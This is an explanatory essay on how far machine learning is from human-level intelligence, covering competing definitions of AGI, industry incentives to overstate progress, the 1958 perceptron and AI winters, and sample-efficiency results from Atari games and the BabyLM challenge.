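# The gap between machine learning and human-level intelligence, and why the AI industry tends to understate it

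## What human-level intelligence means and who gains from claims about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build one, and researchers have argued since the 1950s about how far off it is. Sceptics today hold that systems built with deep learning, the technique behind nearly all prominent AI, are still far from human-level general intelligence, and that the people who build and sell these systems have reasons to say otherwise.

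The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or may be imminent. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Both halves of the sceptics' case therefore depend on what “AGI” means and how it would be measured.

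### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. The first layer takes in numbers that represent an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

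The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training improves them by repetition. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula (the loss) measures how far that output lies from the right answer. An algorithm known as backpropagation then works back through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

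new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

After enough rounds of training, the network usually does well on examples that resemble its training data. Much of the argument about AGI concerns how well it does on examples that don't.

A large language model is a neural network trained this way on text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). It outputs a probability for every candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 10% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The task is narrow, but doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions. They also connect it to tools such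 as a web browser.

When a company releases a model, it normally freezes the weights. A user can paste a manual into a conversation and the model can work from it, but this doesn't change the weights. Software can also save notes and feed them back in later, but that only changes what the model reads. The weights change only if someone trains the model again.

### The definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in print in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would destabilise relations between great powers, and he used the term for the software that would run it. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine,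 piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not think they had to be conscious.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition without the words "industrial or military". It also recounts how Shane Legg, one of the paper's co-authors at Google DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel for a book. Under the definition in the book, published in 2007, a system had to, among other things, learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. A shorter definition spread more widely: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This version does not mention learning or specify which tasks and which people it means.

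OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a DeepMind team, replaces this single threshold with a scale. It rates a system on generality (how wide a range of tasks it handles) and performance (how it compares with people on those tasks). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scale requires the ability to learn new skills, excludes physical tasks, and rates what a system could do, whether or not it has been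 deployed.

ChatGPT as it stood in September 2023 shows how much hangs on the choice.

| Date | Whose definition | What a system must do | Verdict on ChatGPT, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation | No |
| 2001 onwards | Legg and Goertzel | Do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | No |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No, by a wider margin |
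| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Reach a stated percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | "Emerging AGI", the lowest of five levels |
| 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Handle a very wide range of topics, tasks and languages | Yes |

The verdict under Gubrud's definition follows from his own examples, since no chatbot of 2023 could run a mine. The next two verdicts rest on Morris and colleagues, who match Legg's formulation to their "Competent" level, which no public system had then reached, and OpenAI's to "Exceptional". They judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple code but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept all of this and still answer yes, because generality is their only criterion. The negative verdicts are three years old and don't show whether a 2026 system would qualify. The disagreement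 over criteria continues, however. Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first language models, while Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a more formal version of the exercise. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, efficiency in learning or human intelligence testing (including a 2025 scheme covering ten abilities), and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on how much labour AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions, scored them and drew the conclusions,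 so the result is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

Other thresholds differ even more. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) lists one that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, and another from the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus that requires flexible intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sets the threshold at automating nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months.

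A single company's use of the term AGI can also change. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did. A claim to have reached AGI is hard to check when the company making it has several definitions to choose from.

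### Tasks, learning and mechanism

People who say that AI is "far from human level" may mean different kinds of gap. A gap in tasks means that people can do something the system cannot, or can do it more reliably. A gap in learning is a difference in how people and systems acquire skills, and how much data or practice they need. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, is referring to this gap when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. Frozen weights are also part of the learning gap, since a person goes on learning at work and a released model normally does not.

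A gap in mechanism is a difference in how a system works internally. In people, language is a separate faculty. Some patients who lose the use of words through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in language models. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Morris and colleagues exclude mechanism from their definition because language models succeed without learning as people do, and Burnell and colleagues also measure what a system accomplishes, not how. The argument for examining mechanism is that test results cover only the tasks tested. If a system reaches the right answers differently from people, its successes are a less reliable guide to how it will do on unfamiliar problems.

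A system can reach human level in one of these three senses without reaching it in the others. For example, it might equal people at every task in a test, but only after reading thousands of times more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it would still learn far less efficiently than people do. Both sceptics and enthusiasts tend to mistake evidence for one sense for evidence for another.

### Measuring a system against people

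Researchers usually measure AI performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Judging whether a system is at human level also requires a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group can determine whether the system reaches that level. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The same essay could score below the median for one group and above it for the other.

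Contamination occurs when a system's training data contains test questions or answers. Public benchmarks easily end up in text collected from the web. Because training rewards a model for reproducing text, a model trained on a question may answer it without having the ability the question was meant to test. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test sets and an independent audit of tasks and results.

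Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, so two laboratories can honestly report different scores for the same model. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because that is what people use, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then varies with its harness, even though the model itself has not changed.

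### What would show that the industry understates the gap

Understating the gap means claiming that systems are closer to human level than the evidence available at the time supports. Whether a forecast was reasonable therefore depends on the evidence when it was made, not on whether it later came true.

A single claim that went beyond the evidence would prove little about the AI industry. Sceptics must show that such claims recur and that the people making them gain from them, since otherwise the errors might be ordinary mistakes. Anyone who collects only failed boasts will find a pattern whether or not one exists, so the cases must include those in which sceptics were wrong and those in which companies did better by playing their systems down.

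Even a consistent pattern of overstated claims would not show why people make them. Proving deliberate exaggeration would require evidence that the speaker knew better, such as internal documents or test results that contradict the public statement. A sincere optimist would say the same thing in private and stake his own money or career on it. Selection could also produce the pattern without anyone exaggerating. People who expect AGI soon are likelier to join AI companies, and investors are likelier to back the most confident founders, so the average opinion in the industry could run ahead of the evidence even if everyone speaks honestly. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large AI firms, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The gap between that result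 and the forecasts of company heads is as consistent with exaggeration as with selection. The difference matters in practice because rules against misleading investors can be enforced against people who lie, but do little to restrain people who believe their own claims.

### Who gains, and from which claim

The most obvious reward for claiming that human-level AI is close is investment. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to the pitch to investors and keeps money flowing into computing infrastructure that only a handful of firms can afford. Customers choosing a long-term supplier will favour the company that seems to be ahead, and so will recruits who want to be there for the breakthrough. Such claims can also bring prestige, though they haven't always done so. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, talking about building thinking machines marked a researcher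 as "a nutcase".

The influence of AGI claims on policy is harder to establish. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a vast American data-centre project, and a vote in the House of Representatives for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They assert this influence but do not trace it to any legislator's decisions. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied the definition of AGI itself to $100 billion in profits.

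Companies also have reasons not to claim human-level intelligence. A company that says its product equals a human professional invites licensing rules and alarm among the workers it might replace. If the product causes harm, the company's lawyers would rather call it a tool whose output the user should have checked. Warnings that AI is dangerous can lead to regulation, but the AI Now Institute counts them as promotion too, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful. That may be partly right, but if boasts and warnings both count as marketing, almost nothing a laboratory could say would be evidence against the theory.

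An interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Aguilera Briones compares a developer's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect as a public standard even if its technical content is good. But people whose employer has the same interest can still reach opposite conclusions. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. That same year, Morris and her colleagues at Google's AI laboratory answered that generality without reliable performance was not enough.

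Critics also have something to gain or lose from their claims. Hanna and Bender end their article with recommended reading that includes their book, *The AI Con*. Commentators who have predicted failure for a decade have audiences that expect more of the same, and conceding would hurt their reputations. Critics can avoid conceding by redefining human-level intelligence so that machines still fall short, as the field did after machines won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

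## The perceptron of 1958 and the first promises of thinking machines

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, in the late 1950s. The US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on a $2 million Weather Bureau computer. He showed the program squares placed at random on the left or right of its field of view. It learned the difference after thirty or forty squares, and in 100 trials it named the correct side 97 times. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructs the presentation from press reports and interviews.

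The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, the newspaper reported Rosenblatt's forecast that future perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He described instant translation of speech as only one more step away, though a difficult one.

The demonstration gave little support to any of this. The perceptron compared images by how far they overlapped on its "retina", the grid of points that received the picture, and not by shape. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if they had appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt expected training to overcome this problem. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), he calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles in varied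 positions would classify a new one correctly 85% of the time, because a new square would tend to activate the same units as earlier squares. By 1962 he had conceded that simple perceptrons could not transfer what they had learned to a figure that touched none of the same points.

### Who paid and who exaggerated

The laboratory had run the project internally for more than a year before the Navy began to support it in July 1957. Both the laboratory and the Navy welcomed the publicity. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a government body needs press releases to keep public support, and that publicising good work leads "to more support". Rosenblatt gained money, fame and followers, and within a few years perhaps a hundred groups were experimenting with his design.

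Rosenblatt later blamed the press for the exaggeration and compared it to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The surviving evidence doesn't show who in the room first mentioned consciousness. But in his own article, published that summer, Rosenblatt described a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind", and predicted perceptrons that would read handwriting, summarise documents and fly aircraft. The Office of Naval Research's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) described responses becoming specific to clouds, trees and people, although the simulations had covered only simple geometrical forms. When a reporter asked what the perceptron could not do, Rosenblatt answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short" (reprinted by punctum books).

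In the same article, Rosenblatt warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications should not be expected soon. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems. He seems to have been a sincere enthusiast, careful in technical writing and much less so in front of an audience. Even so, the public claims of 1958 greatly understated the gap.

### The learning rule

A minimal perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with its own weight, and a constant b called the bias. Its output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. In the version of the learning rule that became standard (the 1958 design differed in detail), the weights change only after a mistake:

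new weight = old weight + (target − output) × input

The bias changes in the same way, as if its input were always 1. A toy version of the Navy's demonstration needs one input for each side of the field. The target is 1 for a square on the left and 0 for a square on the right, and the weights and bias start at zero.

| Square shown | x₁, x₂ | Sum | Output | Target | w₁, w₂, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
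| Left | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Left | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Right | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

After two mistakes, the perceptron gets both cases right. But it has no concept of a square. Its weights reflect only which side is lit, so a triangle or a smudge would produce the same answers.

Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights performs a classification, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt's, did not believe this at first but later accepted that it was mathematically correct. He then began to ask which classifications no setting of the weights could perform.

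### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the simplest example. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. That puts four conditions on the weights, one for each possible pair of inputs:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so no amount of training can find weights that work. The four pairs are the corners of a square, and the two that need a 1 are diagonally opposite each other. A single layer can only divide the square with one straight line, which cannot separate those two corners from the other two.

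Rosenblatt's full design was less limited than this, because it had a layer of fixed, randomly wired units between the retina and the adjustable weights. If one of those units happened to receive both inputs, the machine could compute exclusive-or. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert therefore analyzed this broader kind of machine. They proved that it can determine whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is exclusive-or, only if at least one fixed unit receives input from every point on the retina. They also proved that it can determine whether a figure is all in one piece only if some unit receives input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. A machine whose units each cover a small part of the picture can do neither task on a large retina.

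A second layer of adjustable weights removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can fire when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 (at least one input is on) and another when it exceeds 1.5 (both are on). The output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off, which is exclusive-or. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers helped, but they had no efficient way to train them. According to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), researchers solved this problem fifteen years after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 by training a hidden layer with backpropagation. The method required units whose output rises smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope to follow.

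According to Olazaran, Minsky had been making his objections since the late 1950s, and the main neural network groups were already in trouble by the mid-1960s. One at Stanford Research Institute moved into robotics. This chronology differs from the usual account, repeated by IISc Connect, in which the 1969 book set off the first "AI winter", a long period of reduced funding and interest.

The critics, Minsky and Papert, belonged to the rival school of symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols. The two schools competed for grants, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" in the research and to a belief that neural networks were wasting money. That motive doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but it is relevant to the pair's unproven and mistaken judgement that adding layers would probably lead nowhere.

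### The forecasts of the symbolic school

Rosenblatt's opponents made larger promises than he did. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs to prove theorems and solve puzzles, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, and most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs.

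In the early 1960s, according to a book extract published by Macmillan, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. John McCarthy founded a laboratory at Stanford with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. All of these deadlines passed without anything close to human-level intelligence. Unlike recent expert surveys, these forecasts included no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how confident the forecasters were.

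*Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". This famous forecast deserves less weight because Minsky denied having said it. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot featured in the article, told Olazaran that the article contained "a lot of rubbish" but had brought his group a lot of notoriety. Olazaran thinks the attention helped the group get funding.

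### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some real results and mistook them for progress towards turning base metal into gold. In that paper and a later book, he argued that the field rested on four untested assumptions: that the brain works like a set of on/off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed in such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts. He thought human skill depends instead on an unspoken sense of the situation, which people draw from their bodies, aims and culture. A driver or a chess master, for example, sizes up the situation and seldom consults a rule.

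McCarthy answered that even if people don't think in rules, a machine might still represent everything they know as rules. That was an open question in 1965, and decades of work on rule-based programs mostly supported Dreyfus.

Dreyfus's most durable point concerns extrapolation. He later gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the belief that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. He compared it to "tree climbing with one's eyes on the moon". A climber who reaches a higher branch makes measurable progress towards the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it. Similarly, raising the perceptron's score from 97 to 100 would have brought it no closer to recognising a face. The weakness of the argument is that some first steps do lead to the goal, and the early success looks the same in either case. Extrapolating from it therefore requires a reason to think that the method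 will keep working as the task changes.

Dreyfus was too pessimistic in places. He implied that AI would soon reach its limits, and he emphasized a ten-year-old's victory over a leading chess program. Papert then arranged for him to play a newer program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. He fairly protested that he had never said computers could not play chess, but his account of expertise gave little reason to expect them to play so well. That account also applied less well to neural networks than to symbolic programs, since a trained network can learn regularities that nobody has written down as rules. In 2007, about five years before the deep learning boom began, he said of AI researchers, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

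### The winters

Funders became disappointed in stages. In 1954, a demonstration of machine translation drew excited headlines using 49 selected Russian sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1966, after about $20 million had been spent, an American review committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and support ended.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for its public funders in 1973 and concluded that it had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives". His main technical argument was combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possible moves may manage a toy problem with three steps and ten options at each, which has 1,000 combinations. With twenty steps there are 10²⁰, and faster computers barely help. McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the problem from the start.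 Funders nevertheless cut back until only a few British universities still did AI research, and large-scale support didn't return until 1983.

The US defence research agency DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered one that understood speech only if the words came in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Broken promises were only part of the reason for the cuts, since a 1969 law had already required the agency to favour research with a direct military purpose. Research continued despite the cuts. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years.

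*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvy, 2018) describes American AI history as a series of booms. Another began in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. In 1984 a conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), discussed whether expectations were again too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which start-ups and military projects failed and funding disappeared within five years. His colleague Roger Schank was more worried. He told the audience that a friend had warned him a decade earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not done so.

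Schank had his own AI company, so he was speaking against his commercial interest. He expected the damage to come from large firms that had staffed AI groups with people who barely knew the field and would soon complain to the government about poor results. Ron Ohlander of DARPA disagreed, because he saw level-headed managers and expected funding to continue. Three years later the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year, largely because ordinary workstations had caught up. In 1988 the government stopped new AI spending under its main military programme. Expert systems had brought real financial gains in the meantime (one saved its owner an estimated $40 million over six years), but they were costly to maintain and could not learn.

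### Why the promises kept coming

Sociologists of science who work on the "sociology of expectations" explain this cycle without assuming dishonesty. They argue that a promise attracts money and allies long before anyone can find out whether it will come true. Once funders accept the promise, the people who made it are obliged to deliver, and they need further promises to keep the funders' support. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern among DARPA's contractors. They had delivered less than they proposed and felt unable to promise less the next time, "so they promised more".

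In his study of the perceptron, Olazaran borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that larger research projects must persuade more people outside the laboratory because they need more outside resources. On this view, the Navy's press event was a normal part of expensive science. The theory predicts that expensive research will come with ambitious claims, but it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, since true claims also attract support.

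According to the standard history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could not progress and that researchers had to give them up. Olazaran (1996) examines their proofs and arguments in detail in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. He argues that this account became official because symbolic AI had won control of money and authority, and that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led people to rewrite the history. He seems right about the verdict on neural networks as a whole, which went well beyond the theorems. His argument is less convincing as a general account of how scientific disputes end. Changes in funding could not have made a single-layer network compute exclusive-or, and the question reopened largely because researchers had a training method that worked.

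Multilayer networks have since done much of what Rosenblatt promised. They read handwriting, recognise faces, translate speech and summarise documents. He had chosen the right family of machines but badly underestimated how long the work would take. In 1958 he wondered whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years". These abilities took about half a century, and they required training methods, data and computers that he did not have. The later success doesn't make his claims reasonable for 1958, but it suggests that people were wrong to treat the missed deadlines as proof that the approach had no future. The best guide at the time was probably Rosenblatt's own 1962 list of unsolved problems. The fourth item was an efficient way to train the earlier layers of connections, and the field revived when researchers found one.

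## The Frostbite experiment and how much data people and machines need

Once researchers could train networks with many layers, machines began to match people at tasks far beyond the perceptron's abilities. In 2015 DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. On 29 of them it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, DeepMind's threshold for human level. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) picked Frostbite, a game that DQN played badly, and asked how much practice the program and the tester had each needed.

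### Minutes against weeks

In Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and get back to it before the temperature drops to zero. Ice floes drift left and right across the water. Jumping onto a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Water, bears and other hazards are fatal, and fish are worth extra points. A good jump therefore depends on where the floes will be several jumps later.

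The tester had about two hours of practice. DQN trained on 200 million frames, about 924 hours (38 days) of continuous play, and reused each one about eight more times. It ended with less than 10% of the tester's score. By 2016 improved versions had reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. After two hours, the version that reached 83% was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It was at 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

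Two of the paper's authors then tried the game themselves, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After about five minutes of practice they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, and within twenty minutes both had passed 6,700. The tester averaged 4,335. This was an informal trial by two people with a stake in the result, and their scores came from single games, while the tester's was an average of thirty. Even after a generous correction for these problems, people would still have needed only minutes of practice, compared with weeks for the machine.

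### Why DQN learned so slowly

For each possible action, DQN estimates a value, Q: the points it can expect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. After every move, training compares the old estimate with what happened:

error = (points just scored + γ × highest Q in the new situation) − old Q

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later points count slightly less. Suppose a jump scores 10 points, the best Q afterwards is 50 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 10 + 0.99 × 50 = 59.5. If the old estimate was 40, the error is 19.5, and training changes the weights to raise the estimate. Credit for a distant reward has to pass back through the estimates for all the moves in between, which takes many repetitions. Frostbite makes this easier by awarding points for each active floe. Without those points, DQN would have had to complete an igloo by accident before it could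 learn that igloos were valuable.

Everything DQN learns this way concerns the score. Lake and colleagues list other goals a player might be given, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by a narrow margin, or touching every floe exactly once. A person who knows Frostbite can attempt any of these immediately, but DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues therefore saw a difference in kind as well as in speed. In their view, DQN recognised patterns that went with high scores, while people built a model of how the game worked and could use it for any purpose.

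"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" argues that learning Frostbite as quickly as people do requires several abilities, two of which appear in infancy. Intuitive physics is the expectation that objects persist, hold together and move along continuous paths, so a new player sees floes and birds where DQN receives only coloured pixels. Intuitive psychology is the ability to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour, so someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without dying. People also form causal models (jumping on a white floe adds a block), compose new ideas from familiar parts, and learn to learn, so that experience with one game makes the next one easier.

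A second test used handwritten characters, which people can recognise after seeing a single example. After training on five alphabets, the best deep networks made errors 23% of the time, against 4% for people. A program written by some of the same researchers, which builds characters out of pen strokes, matched people after training on the same alphabets. But its designers had built in some of the knowledge it relied on, so the result supports the value of such knowledge more than it shows how a machine could acquire it.

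### The two-hour benchmark

Researchers later turned sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs, into a competition. The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play. To combine games with different scoring, researchers rescale the results:

human-normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

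Random play therefore gets 0% and the tester 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, the first program to outscore the tester on average, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, which reached a similar level with much less computing. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%.

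The averages hide enormous differences between games.

| Game | EfficientZero, % of tester | BBF, % of tester |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,432 | 1,281 |
| Road Runner | 226 | 427 |
| Frostbite | 5 | 54 |
| Seaquest | 2 | 3 |
| Private Eye | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Scoring at fourteen times the tester's level on one game can offset failures on many others in an average. EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games, and BBF on 12. The claim that BBF achieves "super-human performance" is based on the average of the middle half of its runs, which was 104.5% of the tester's level. Its median was 92%. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that no program had matched the tester on all 26 games without far more than two hours of data. But a reader who got no further than their subtitle, "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency", would think the problem was solved, so the paper understates the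 gap even if all its numbers are correct.

Frostbite remained difficult. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% across the benchmark but only 722 points on Frostbite, about 15% of the tester's level. It lists 3,377 points for an older program, DreamerV3, while *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists 909 for the same program, so single-game results need some caution. Programs can beat the tester on every game if they practise for long enough. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes one that did so on all 57 games of a larger collection, using 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play. An earlier program had needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

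These results only partly support the diagnosis of 2016. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and uses it to look ahead. When Ye and colleagues removed the part of training that checks the model's predictions against what happens next, the median score fell from 109% to 34%. But BBF did about as well without planning. It used a larger network and made eight training updates for every move, using more computation to learn more from each experience. It also started every game from random weights, whereas the tester had a lifetime of experience, and it still beat the tester on 12 games after the same amount of practice. The claim that deep learning needs hundreds of times more practice than people do is therefore out of date for many Atari games, though it still holds for some.

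### Children's words and models' tokens

Language shows a much larger difference. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 11 trillion words:

11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

At a child's rate, hearing that much language would take more than a million years.

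The ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. Children also learn from more than words. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. On that view, a child learns "cup" from handling cups as well as from hearing the word. This could explain some of the child's advantage, but blind children also become fluent speakers, so sight, at least, is not essential.

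A fairer comparison trains a machine on as much language as a child encounters and tests only what a child would learn from it. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM challenge, which limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words in its main tracks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that, on the organisers' tests, the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy material first, but this mostly failed. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, and that entries using more computation tended to score higher. No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline.

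The tests mostly cover grammar and fairly simple language understanding. The results suggest that a network can learn much of a language's structure from about as many words as a child hears, and that most of the trillions of words used in commercial training add knowledge and breadth. As on Atari, the networks need less data partly because they use more computation, since entrants can run the same text through them repeatedly. The contest doesn't show that a small model can hold a sensible conversation or reason as a teenager does.

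### Learning after training

Sample efficiency matters most when a learner meets something new, which is why François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by it. But a language model with frozen weights doesn't learn on the job, even slowly. As models have improved at tasks they can finish in a single session, continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep skills during use, has become a prominent candidate for the main ability that models still need for AGI. A 2025 assessment modelled on human intelligence tests gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, zero for storing long-term memories.

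Developers can't simply keep training a network continuously, because it stores all its knowledge in the same weights. Adjusting them for a new task can destroy what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the damage, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to process it again.

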